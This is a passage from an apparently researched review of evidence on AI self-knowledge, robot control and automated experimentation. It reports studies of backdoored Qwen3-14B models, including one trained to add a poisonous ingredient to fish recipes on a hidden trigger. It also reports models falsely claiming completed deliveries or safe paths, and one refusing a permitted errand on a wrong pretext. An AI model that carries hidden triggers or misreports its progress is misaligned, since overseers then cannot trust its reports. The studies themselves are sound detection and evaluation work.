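The researchers acknowledge several limitations. Their study covers nine public evaluations, and models may have recognised some of them as tests and behaved unusually well. The researchers tested only low levels of private reasoning, and asking for a single number may have missed knowledge that depends on circumstances. They also can't fully distinguish a model that doesn't know how it behaves from one that misreports it. In evaluations where models act as agents, they saw only the opening of each task before making their predictions, so poor scores there may reflect how hard it is to forecast a long interaction.

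### Predicting which questions a model will get right

Capability is the only one of the nine evaluations that measures what a model can do, so it is the closest to the statement "I could run experiments". The models answered 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 subjects, 23 of which were in the frozen test split. The task was to predict which subjects a model would do well or badly in.

Self-reports scored +0.06. This is surprisingly low, because a model could have done well without any private knowledge, by judging which subjects are hard for language models in general. In an earlier round of tests, the researchers also asked each small model about every small model by name. Every other model was better than Llama 3.3 70B at predicting which subjects Llama would do well in, scoring between +0.29 and +0.50 compared with Llama's +0.07.

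Seeing the exact questions raised the self-prediction score to +0.43. A model that sees a question can start working on it, and may then notice that it is difficult. In the earlier round, models saw the questions and predicted how a different, named model would do. Their predictions matched their own results (+0.28) better than the named model's results (+0.21), which suggests that they learned something about their own abilities from reading the questions and used it even when predicting another model. In the final test, though, models' self-predictions matched their own results only slightly better than other models' results (+0.43 against +0.40).

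A question about an imaginary body gives a model only a description, which puts it in the position of the models that scored +0.06.

The other models' actual results were by far the best guide, with a correlation of +0.83. To make this prediction, the researchers averaged the other models' accuracy in each subject, without asking the tested model anything. They also estimated how much of a model's reliable variation was specific to it:

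model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's results and the average of the other models' results, and c is the noise ceiling. If r were 0.83 and c were 0.85, the model-specific share of the reliable variation would be 1 − (0.83 / 0.85)², or about 5%. Blandfort and Pawar's estimate for Capability is about 4%. Nearly all the reliable variation was therefore shared across models, so subjects that were hard for one model were usually hard for the others.

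If the model-specific share is 4%, the other models' results reach √0.96, or about 98%, of the highest correlation that the noise allows. Even a model with perfect knowledge of its own abilities could improve on that only slightly. Capability is therefore a poor test of whether models can introspect, because hardly anything in it was specific to each model.

Blandfort and Pawar also caution that Capability doesn't measure self-knowledge alone, since a model might know which answer it would choose without knowing whether that answer is correct. This matters less to someone asking whether a model could run an experiment, because they need to know whether the experiment would succeed as well as what the model would try.

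The correlation of +0.83 is about which subjects are harder, so it doesn't show which model is better overall. A new model may score much higher than the average of earlier ones in every subject and still do worst in the same subjects. Judging a new model from other models' results therefore requires adjusting for its overall level, for instance by comparing the models on related tasks. Self-reports were also unreliable about overall level. Models working from a description underestimated their accuracy by 8 points on average, but when they could see the questions they overestimated it by 7, as models also did in the coding studies.

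Other models' results did not predict a model's behaviour on the evaluation where models could break an airline's policy. About 97% of the reliable variation there was specific to the model, and the correlation with other models' behaviour was −0.09. Self-reports did no better, with a correlation of +0.01. Whether a model can get a robot to hold a glass slide may follow the pattern of Capability, because a task that is hard for one model is likely to be hard for similar ones. What a model would choose to do with a free week in a laboratory may be much more specific to that model. Blandfort and Pawar tested neither, but their results suggest that anyone asking whether a model could run an experiment should first check how similar models did with similar equipment.

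### Stated preferences and actual choices

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compares what models say they prefer with what they choose. The researchers measured five leading models' preferences among various entities in two ways, with highly consistent results. Without being told to act on these preferences, all five models gave donation advice that favoured the entities they preferred, and they refused more often to recommend donations to the ones they liked less.

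The same stated preferences helped predict what a model would recommend, but revealed little about how well it performed. On reading questions, two models were slightly more accurate when the question involved an entity they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no significant difference. Slama and colleagues found no evidence that preferences affected performance on complex tasks that the models carried out as agents.

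A model's preferences may affect how hard it tries. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a test in which models had to send money with a tool that always returned an error. All the models tried more times for some recipients than for others, and the number of attempts correlated with how much they said they would like a donation to that recipient. Persistence could matter in a laboratory, where equipment often fails, but retrying a tool that can't work doesn't bring a model closer to completing an experiment.

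Several studies report differences between what models say and what they choose. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the principle a model says it follows when asked general questions with the principle that governs its choices in specific scenarios. They had to leave Claude out of this comparison because its answers to the general questions were too neutral to show a consistent preference. They describe their work as an early investigation and say the results may not apply to models' behaviour more broadly.

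*Mind the Gap* (Pranav Mahajan and co-authors, 2026) examines how the method of asking affects the gap between stated and revealed preferences. Lydia Nottingham, one of the co-authors, criticises some of Gu's prompts in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*. She objects to counting a forced choice of pronoun for a nurse or an engineer as gender bias. She also objects to prompts that give the model a human identity, such as Peter, an attractive man with an income of $80,000. A model asked to be Peter may make a choice that differs from its stated principle because it is playing a role.

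The gap also appears with other kinds of prompts. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) had models play three games that set their own payoff against other interests. When asked directly about their preferences, the models seemed more concerned about others and the environment than their choices in the games suggested. But their choices in one game helped to predict their choices in another, so past behaviour was useful evidence about later behaviour, as it was in *Strangers to Themselves*.

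These results are easier to reconcile by looking at what each study asked the model to predict or do. A model that says it prefers one charity and then recommends it has expressed nearly the same judgement twice. Choices in the games are less directly tied to the stated preference, because the model has to weigh that preference against a payoff. Success at a complex task also depends on skill and on what happens along the way, and Slama and colleagues found that stated preferences did not predict it. Self-predictions likewise worked best for short responses, after training on many examples of the model's own behaviour, and worst when the model had only a description of the situation.

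The studies also use different standards of success. Blandfort and Pawar point out that earlier work on stated preferences, whether it found agreement or gaps, had no baseline that predicted behaviour without consulting the model. If most assistants prefer the same charities and recommend them, a model's stated preference will match its advice, but so would a guess based on other assistants. The match can still help someone predict the advice, but it isn't evidence that the model has any knowledge specific to itself.

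Kutsyk and Zieliński obtained much more specific self-reports by training a model to give them. They used eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. One version switched to French when the prompt contained a secret marker, and another added a poisonous ingredient only to recipes that involved fish. The models didn't normally disclose these behaviours. Kutsyk and Zieliński think this is because training a model to take on the assistant's character makes it describe itself in general terms, such as helpful and harmless.

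To get past this, they ran each model on up to 500 prompts from the data that had taught it the behaviour, and on an equal number of ordinary prompts. They took the average difference in the network's internal activity between the two sets as a pattern associated with the behaviour. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to keep that pattern active while the model answered questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" The training also stopped the model from performing the behaviour, such as answering in French, instead of describing it.

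The method detected all seven hidden behaviours. An older method, which trains one adapter on many models and applies it to new ones, ranged from near-perfect detection to none. Where it failed, more than 95% of its reports described behaviours that the model didn't have. The new method roughly halved the rate of these false reports, but it requires access to the network's parameters and to the data used to train the network to show the behaviour.

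## What models do when given a body

Researchers can test what a model says it could do with a body by connecting it to a real or simulated one. In the tests so far, the same model has often succeeded with one set of controls and failed with another, so the outcome depends on details that the phrase "if I had a body" leaves out.

### Steering a robot with simple commands

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) had six language models run errands in an office with a small wheeled robot. The researchers work at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real settings. The robot has a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms, and its own software builds a map and avoids obstacles. The model picks from commands such as driving a set distance, turning, taking a photo, going to a point on the map or messaging someone on Slack. The researchers chose a simple robot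 so the test would measure planning and judgement and require almost no motor skill.

The job, borrowed from a scene in the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, was to pass the butter. The researchers tested the whole delivery and parts of it separately, and each model attempted each task five times. Three people also did the tasks, using the same tools through a web page. They did not know the tasks or the office layout beforehand.

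| Task | What success required | Best result by a model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Drive to the exit and find the packages there | 100% (three models) | 100% |
| Infer | Say which package probably contains butter | 80% (Grok 4) | 100% |
| Absence | Notice that the user has left their desk, then ask or keep looking | 0% | 100% |
| Wait | Stay until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% (three models) | 67% |
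| Plan | Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 metres | 60% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 100% |
| Whole delivery | Collect the butter, deliver it and return to the charger within 15 minutes | 40% (four models) | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 40%, the best of the models, while people averaged 95%. It succeeded only once more than Claude Opus 4.1 (12 of 30 attempts against 11), but the gap between models and people is much too large to be explained by the small number of attempts. The gap also bears on the fourth premise of the argument from the statement to ability, that a body would supply only the opportunity. People did the job with the same commands, so the robot did supply the opportunity, and most of the models' failures came from how they used it.

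Even the 60% that Claude Opus 4.1 scored on route planning overstates its ability. Sharrock and colleagues attribute the score to luck, because the models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the kitchen, ignoring walls. After repeated failures, the robot sometimes drifted around a corner and came within range. Kenny's hopeless darts player also hit the bull by luck. Extra training for robots didn't help either. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google tuned to reason about physical surroundings, averaged 27%.

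These models date from 2025, and one part of the evidence has changed a great deal since. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that in August 2025 eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, split into two teams and tried to get robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of the eight tasks, compared with six for the other team, and took about half as long on the tasks that both finished. Anthropic pointed out that this did not test what Claude could do by itself. The organisers had tested that before the event, and Claude Opus 4.1, the same model the team used, got stuck on the preliminary step of connecting to the robot (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, *Project Fetch*, 2026).

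By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 could do most of the work alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot dog, typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and allowed it to move on to each new task. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it 361. Opus 4.7 also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude. Both teams were new to robotics, so the comparison doesn't show how the model would fare against a specialist.

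Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it all the way back. The human teams' programs had also failed at this, although people using the manufacturer's controller could nudge the ball back. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could probably do the same with more time and a better scaffold, but nobody has shown this yet.

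Opus 4.7 was faster than anyone at connecting to a camera and reading its data, which are programming tasks. Nudging a ball, like closing the tap in a titration, instead requires watching what happens and responding in time.

### Control interfaces

In both tests, the robots' own software moved the individual wheels or legs, so the models didn't have to. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the work they left to such software. They tested twelve models from five companies, mostly in simulation, on several robots and through four control interfaces.

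| Control interface | What the model produces | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Forces on a legged robot's joints, or small movements of an arm's gripper, one step at a time | No model stood a humanoid robot up. Models completed 0 to 5.5% of arm tasks |
| Writing a controller | A Python program that reads the sensors and commands the motors | The best programs kept a robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds. None stood the humanoid up |
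| Training a controller | The rewards, network design and schedule for training a new policy by trial and error | GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the best controllers for legged robots. None stood the humanoid up |
| Using a pretrained policy | Walking speeds and turns, or a decision about each arm movement that the policy proposes | Models completed simple navigation tasks, and far more arm tasks than under direct control |

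When models controlled a legged robot directly, the researchers paused the simulation during each decision. Balancing in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, and the models needed several seconds for each one. Because of the pauses, slow responses don't explain the models' failures in this test. Even with the pauses, no model stood the humanoid up from the floor in any attempt.

The researchers didn't pause the robot arm simulation, because an arm fixed to a table doesn't fall over. The model saw camera images, read the gripper's force sensors, and wrote seven numbers to control the gripper's movement. Each model made 200 attempts at kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. Mythos Preview did best, with 11 successes (5.5%), and many models had none. Newer models reached, touched and grasped objects more often than older ones before failing.

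The interface also affected which model looked best. The researchers invented a pinball game, TwinFlipper, so that it could not have been in any model's training data. Only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a good controller for the game, although it was relatively weak through the other interfaces. On the simple control problems, newer Claude models mostly started no better than older ones but improved much more after seeing the results of their first attempts, so comparing only first attempts would have missed most of the progress.

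The arm's pretrained policy was MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, which is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model accepted, changed or replaced it. This raised every language model's success substantially. But on the 40 standard tasks, MolmoAct did better without a language model supervising it, so the combined system's success on those tasks is weak evidence of the language model's own ability.

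The researchers then set three new tasks on which MolmoAct alone never succeeded. Mythos Preview, supervising MolmoAct, completed a significant share of them, and Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 also did better than MolmoAct alone. Each model had only 36 attempts, so the size of the gains is uncertain, but the language models clearly helped on these tasks. On the familiar tasks, Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode good suggestions too often.

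A much smaller change had a similarly large effect. The researchers gave the models a cursor, a red X that a model could move over the gripper camera's picture to get the identity and distance of the object there. This raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the kitchen tasks from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects contained the same sort of information but hardly helped. When models steered the robot dog through its built-in walking policy, a compass reading helped more consistently than any extra camera view, which suggests that the main thing they lacked was the direction the robot was facing.

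Whether Mythos Preview could move dishes with an arm depends on how it controls the arm, even if the arm, kitchen and network stay the same. A model's claim about what it could do with a body can be false for the plain arm and much closer to true for the arm with a cursor. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) sorts the ways of controlling a robot into five categories, according to what the model outputs and what turns that output into movement.

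The cursor is a problem for the fourth premise because it supplied part of the perception, measuring distances that the model had failed to judge from the picture. A defender can answer that carpenters still get credit for work they measure with a ruler. The comparison seems fair for an instrument the model has to aim and read, but less fair for MolmoAct, which can complete the standard tasks without the model.

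Based on the same results, Berman and colleagues also warn that testing a model alone will understate what the whole system can do, because anyone who deployed the model on a robot would probably give it a competent controller. A model's failure at direct control therefore doesn't show that its claim is false for every body.

Six of the twelve models were Anthropic's own, and the company designed the tests and decided what to report. But it gave every model the same tasks, prompts and scoring, and it reported many failures by Claude. Independent tests are still needed, though several appeared in the autumn of 2026.

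### Talk and misjudged progress

Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced the most theatrical text in any of these tests while Sharrock and colleagues were still developing their office robot. The battery was running down, the charging dock had malfunctioned, and the model kept receiving the instruction to dock. Its first replies were plain and accurate: docking had timed out, the battery was at 19%, and a person should check the dock. Some twenty failures later, its output included a statement that the system had "ACHIEVED CONSCIOUSNESS AND CHOSEN CHAOS", along with mock error messages, a therapy session for the robot and a musical about docking.

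None of this helped the robot charge. The dock was faulty, so the failure isn't evidence that the model drove badly, and Sonnet 3.5 was not one of the six models the researchers scored. The episode does show that a model can write fluently and at length as a robot in trouble without this helping it run the robot, and the dull early replies were much more useful. The researchers couldn't reproduce the outburst in newer models, though Claude Sonnet 4 used more capitals and emojis each time it failed to charge.

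Other models' statements also failed to match their actions, though less dramatically. When someone asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to pass the butter, it recognised the cartoon, quoted the robot's line about its purpose, and didn't do the task. Grok 4 said it had delivered the butter and drove to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. Llama 4 Maverick declined to fetch butter because it had no arms, although its instructions explained that people could put things on its tray. Its pessimism was justified, since it averaged 7%, but the reason it gave was wrong.

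Telling a model what kind of body it had helped only partly. Before the researchers told it that the robot had wheels, the model would drive it down stairs. Afterwards, the model began to avoid stairs, but it often couldn't tell them from a ramp, and it drove off the edge of some stairs while trying to photograph them to warn people.

Models also misjudged their surroundings. Berman and colleagues asked several models to walk a real robot dog up to a table marked with a large blue X, about 25 feet away. Many stopped too far from it. Older models often missed the table, and some claimed to be getting closer while moving away. In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 saw a small bin to the left of a crosshair on its camera image and confidently said the path was safe. The bin was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

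The researchers also asked the models to make one loop around the office corridors. Every model failed, whatever help the researchers gave it. Models walked past visible openings without detecting them, or acted as if they had just turned into a corridor when they hadn't, and often went the wrong way. Newer models lined themselves up better than older ones. These were informal trials without success rates.

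Skills that work well separately can also fail in combination when the picture of the surroundings is wrong. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* reports a test in which models wrote software for an indoor drone that had to find and follow a person. Andon Labs built and ran the test, and Anthropic had no access to it. The job has five parts: building a map from video, locating the drone on it, flying between rooms, recognising the person and following them. People working with coding agents had set a standard for the models to match on each part.

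Claude Fable 5 met the standard on every part except building the map. With the real drone, it followed a person more closely than the reference program did. But errors in its map caused errors in navigation, and it flew the drone into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway.

"Met the standard" here means that a model did so at least once in ten simulated runs. On average, Fable 5 reached the standard on three of the five parts, and Anthropic estimates that models' consistent performance lags about six months behind their best. A model's statement that it could fly a drone might therefore be true only of its best runs.

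### Direct control in autumn 2026

The poor results for direct control of an arm no longer hold for the best models. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on 12 collections of robot-arm tasks. Astra wrote numerical targets, such as gripper positions or joint angles, and received new camera images after each action. It did substantially better than specialised robot policies that also had no training on those tasks. The tasks differ from Anthropic's, so the results can't be compared directly with the 5.5%.

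Astra had to state in a note what each action was meant to achieve. The researchers then used Astra as a judge to decide from the images whether the action had achieved this. Only 0.2% of failed actions went wrong because Astra acted on a different object, category or order from the one in its note. The notes were therefore a good guide to what Astra was about to try, but not to whether it would succeed, which depended mostly on physical precision.

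Failing to grasp or hold on to an object was the most common problem in nine of the ten collections that didn't focus on touch. Three in five of these failures happened as the gripper closed, often because it pinched only an edge or closed beside the object. When fitting parts together, Astra usually grasped the part but couldn't line it up to within millimetres.

Astra was good at recovering from mistakes. Half of its successful attempts included at least one failed action, and it eventually corrected 58% of the failures the researchers analysed. But it corrected only about one in three alignment failures, and taking more actions didn't help. This would matter in a laboratory, where the work includes fitting tubes into racks and slides into holders. Astra also still sometimes misjudged its progress. In 9.5% of grasp failures, it went on lifting or carrying an object it had already dropped.

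Du and colleagues used Astra to judge Astra, which is an obvious weakness, so they checked its judgments against human labels for 400 actions. Astra agreed with people 79% of the time about the outcome of an action and 81% of the time about the cause of a failure. Agreement rose above 90% after the people reviewed the disagreements, but by then they could read Astra's explanations, which may have swayed them.

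Other results from these months range from perfect to zero. *VIA* (2026) let ordinary coding agents operate robots through a visual interface. With the same interface, OpenAI's agent succeeded 38% of the time running on GPT-5.6 Terra, 73% on GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% on GPT-6 Astra, so the choice of model matters as well as the choice of controls. But in *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), three leading models failed every test task in a set meant to resemble real physical work. On 25 easier tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 32%, and success rates were lower for robots with more independently moving parts.

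The form of the commands also mattered, even among types of direct control. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), models succeeded in 20% of attempts when they commanded an arm's joints directly and in 40% when they wrote out several frames of movement at a time.

### Searching, inspecting and testing

An experimenter has to find things out as well as handle objects. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) has ten tasks in which a robot starts without a fact it needs and has to discover it by acting. The robot is an arm on a moving base in a simulated kitchen. The model sees three camera images, commands the arm or the base, and can make up to 200 decisions. It ends the task by pressing a button, and only the state of the kitchen at that moment counts.

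Five leading models made 500 attempts each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 23% of its attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 in 14%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 12%, Claude Fable 5.1 in 11% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 2%. Some tasks were searches, and others required the robot to turn or open objects to inspect them. The four tasks in the table are the closest to experiments, because the model can learn the hidden fact only by trying something and observing the result.

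| Task | What the model has to find out | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle Box | The order in which sliding bolts come free | 96% | 68% |
| Stamp Composition | The pattern that each stamp prints, and its rotation | 14% | 2% |
| Wobbly Stand | Which legs are short, by watching where a ball rolls | 10% | 24% |
| Odd Parcel | Which parcel is different, by comparing groups on a balance | 10% | 8% |

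The Puzzle Box scores include versions in which the model can see how the bolts block one another and versions in which a cover hides the bolts, so the model has to learn this from its own trials. On boxes with equally long chains of bolts, Astra and Opus 5.5 both succeeded 94% of the time without the cover. With it, Astra succeeded 96% of the time and Opus 5.5 only 37%. In about half of its failures, Opus 5.5 pulled a blocked bolt three or more times without changing its plan.

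Clumsiness explains only a minority of the failures. Liu and colleagues tested the physical skills separately, telling the models everything they would otherwise have had to discover. Astra succeeded in 80% of these tests, Opus 5.5 in 81% and Sol in 72%. In the full tasks, the researchers attributed 18–21% of the three models' failures to faulty execution and 43–46% to not gathering the necessary evidence. Often the missing object was in a cupboard or box that the model never opened, although the container had appeared in the camera images at least five times. In Odd Parcel, the models put 71–84% of the wrongly chosen parcels into the box before they had done enough weighing to tell whether those parcels were odd.

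Models also damaged the evidence as they collected it. To read a label under a mug full of small balls, they tipped the mug and spilled the balls onto the floor, although each scene included an empty bowl to hold them. They used the bowl in at most 8 of 50 attempts. When they later tried to recover a loose ball, they succeeded 4 times out of 38.

This is stronger evidence about premise 4 than the failures of direct control, which can always be blamed on the controls. Here the models could make most of the required movements, but they still stopped looking too soon or decided before they had the data, which are failures of experimental method. The limit of 200 decisions explains some failures, especially Sol's, but very few of Opus 5.5's.

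A pretrained policy did not solve the problem this time. The researchers trained one, π0.5, on 5,000 demonstrations of the tasks and tested it in kitchens it hadn't seen. It succeeded in 2% of Puzzle Box attempts and failed every attempt at the other tasks. It has no memory of earlier steps, which an investigation almost always needs. Anthropic had found that a policy did better alone than under a language model's supervision, so whether the policy or the language model contributes more to a robot's success also depends on the task.

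Pressing the button amounts to saying that the task is finished. Astra pressed it in most attempts, and 27% of its presses were correct. Opus 5.5 often gave up instead, and 30% of its presses were correct. Success required a press, so the likelihood ratio for "finished" is 1 divided by the share of failed attempts that also ended with a press. Calculated from the published percentages, that share is roughly 82% for Astra and 37% for Opus 5.5, which gives ratios of about 1.2 and 2.7. A press was therefore weaker evidence of success from Astra than from Opus 5.5, even though Astra operated the robot better.

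## What models do when given experiments to run

A model can run experiments without a robot body. Automated laboratories have machines that measure out liquids, keep samples warm and read the results, and a model can use them by sending a file. Research in computer science often needs only a computer. The model has almost no physical work to do in these settings, so it is easier to see how well it does the rest of an experiment.

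### The steps of an experiment

Someone who runs an experiment has to choose a question, design a test, carry it out, notice when something goes wrong, interpret the results and report them. Each of these can take several steps, and a mistake in one can ruin everything after it. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that looks up positions in the wrong version of a genome, which can invalidate any biological conclusion it then draws.

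Small error rates compound over the steps of an experiment. If a model gets each of ten independent steps right 90% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To get all ten right 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99% of the time.

A model's overall success rate doesn't show which steps it does badly. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time succeeds in about 35% of its experiments, and so does a model that gets nine steps right 99% of the time and the tenth only 38% of the time. If a person takes over one step, the first model's success rate rises only to 39%, while the second's rises to 91% if that step is its weak one. A good result from a model and people working together can therefore hide a serious weakness in the model, so it matters which steps the people did.

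A model that notices its own mistakes can often repeat the step, so noticing faults can make up for weakness elsewhere.

### GPT-5 in an automated laboratory

"Autonomous chemical research with large language models", a 2023 *Nature* paper by Daniil Boiko and co-authors, describes Coscientist, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that directed chemistry experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that, in a much larger project, GPT-5 had lowered the cost of making a protein.

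The project used cell-free protein synthesis, in which scientists break open bacteria and use the extract to make a protein outside living cells. They add DNA that encodes the protein, along with salts, sugars and other chemicals. These ingredients affect one another, so the best mixture is hard to predict.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how GPT-5 designed mixtures to make a green fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible. Each design filled a plate of 384 small wells with 78 mixtures, four copies of each, plus controls. Robots prepared the plate, kept it warm, usually for 20 hours, and then measured how brightly each well glowed, which shows how much protein it contains. GPT-5 received the results and designed the next round. The six rounds used 480 plates, and the project as a whole tested about 36,000 mixtures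 in six months.

The cheapest mixture produced the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, which Olsen and co-authors published in 2025. It also yielded 27% more protein per litre.

| Step | GPT-5 | Software and robots | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Nothing | Nothing | Chose the process, the protein and the goal of lowering its cost |
| Designing | Chose the ingredients and amounts for each mixture, and suggested new ingredients | Checked that the robots could carry out each design | Set the limits on designs and bought the new ingredients |
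| Carrying out | Nothing | Mixed, incubated and measured the samples | Wrote all the robot procedures, prepared the extract and other materials, and loaded the machines |
| Noticing faults | Pointed out that copies of the same mixture gave very different results | Recorded errors in handling liquids | Tested the liquids by hand and changed several of them |
| Interpreting | Analysed each round and proposed explanations | Calculated the yields | Guided and checked GPT-5's overall conclusions |
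| Reporting | Wrote laboratory notebook entries | Returned the data | Wrote the paper |

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the software check prevented "paper experiments", which look plausible in writing but which the robots can't perform. The researchers had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail the check. Of the 480 plates that the robots ran, only two had fundamental design flaws. In one of them, GPT-5 made a mistake converting nanolitres to microlitres, and every well contained only glucose and ribose. The low error rate was the result of GPT-5 and the check together, and it would have been higher without the check.

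The saving was also partly due to people. The cost of a gram depends on two things:

cost per gram = cost per litre of mixture ÷ grams of protein per litre

Based on the published figures, a litre of the cheapest mixture cost about $1,283, compared with $1,676 for the earlier recipe. Roughly five-sixths of the saving came from using less bacterial extract and DNA. But the paper's methods section lists these lower amounts as standard settings for the experiments, so people seem to have made this part of the saving. GPT-5 still had to find recipes that gave a high yield with those amounts.

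It isn't clear how much of the higher yield was due to GPT-5 either, because several things changed before costs and yields improved sharply in the fourth round. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff improved the extract and changed the DNA. The researchers then gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access and the paper by Olsen and co-authors.

The headline figures come from follow-up tests that people did by hand in small tubes, where the reactions get more oxygen. The cheapest mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' plates. Another of GPT-5's mixtures yielded 0.72 grams per litre in the plates, compared with about 0.25 for the earlier recipe.

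The best evidence of GPT-5's own contribution is that it suggested trying ribose, potassium phosphate and cheaper building blocks for RNA before it saw the paper by Olsen and co-authors. These ingredients had been critical to the savings in that paper. By contrast, when Smith and colleagues had another language model play a senior scientist and score the designs, the best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs.

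Replacing GPT-5 with a weaker model or an ordinary optimisation program would show how much the laboratory depended on it. Researchers had used machine learning on this kind of reaction before, but Smith and colleagues report no such comparison in the same laboratory. They optimised the reaction for only one protein. When they tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, they detected nine, but only six in amounts large enough to see with a standard laboratory method. All the authors were current or former employees of the two companies, which also paid for the work.

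Later in 2026, models also did well at designing and interpreting experiments while people did the laboratory work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Two outside laboratories tested the designs. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a second experiment, in which Claude Opus 5 received a contract laboratory's raw measurements and a two-sentence prompt. It calculated that a compound was 96.4% pure, and the laboratory's own figure was 96.33%.

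### Written knowledge and skill at the bench

Ginkgo's staff did part of the physical work for GPT-5, but they were experienced, so their success doesn't show whether a model's written knowledge is enough for someone who has never done the work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use leading models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other had only the internet. Both groups worked on a series of biology procedures for eight weeks without human guidance. The core series was completed by 5.2% of the people with models and 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.759).

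Models had been outperforming experts on written tests of biology, so the trial suggests that such knowledge doesn't readily become skill in the lab. But so few people finished that the result fits either a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. The novices also had to know what to ask and how to describe what they saw. A newer model, or one that could see the bench and direct each step, might have helped them more.

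### Open questions in AI research

Experiments on AI systems don't require a body. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers by other researchers that hadn't been published yet, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when tables of data no longer resemble a model's usual data.

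Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, the framework the MIT Media Lab project used. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented processors for experiments, and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and produced complete papers. People intervened only to fix a fault in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of eleven colleagues of the researchers had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

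But the original authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. However, the agents tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned to explore three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but it stopped after five hours because the first method showed some promise. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it had tried could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

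The agents got criticism but didn't use it well. A separate reviewing agent, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments. They also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

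Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well as the reviewing agent. The results therefore don't show whether the agent can tell good research from bad, which would require testing it on some good papers too.

Kirgis and colleagues point out several weaknesses in their study. It covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed to find an answer. Some of the lead researchers were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

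The researchers repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures. The new agent used real data where the others had relied mostly on artificial changes, but it made most of the same mistakes. It also used its whole budget in just over two days, while the Claude agents had used less than half of theirs. Stronger models have come out since, so the best current agents may not fail in the same ways.

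### Research with a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better on research problems that came with a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. People chose the behaviours, the models and the tests. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to train the small model, and trained it for about 30 minutes at a time. A separate program scored each attempt, and the agents used the scores to plan the next one.

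For each test, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement an attempt had achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

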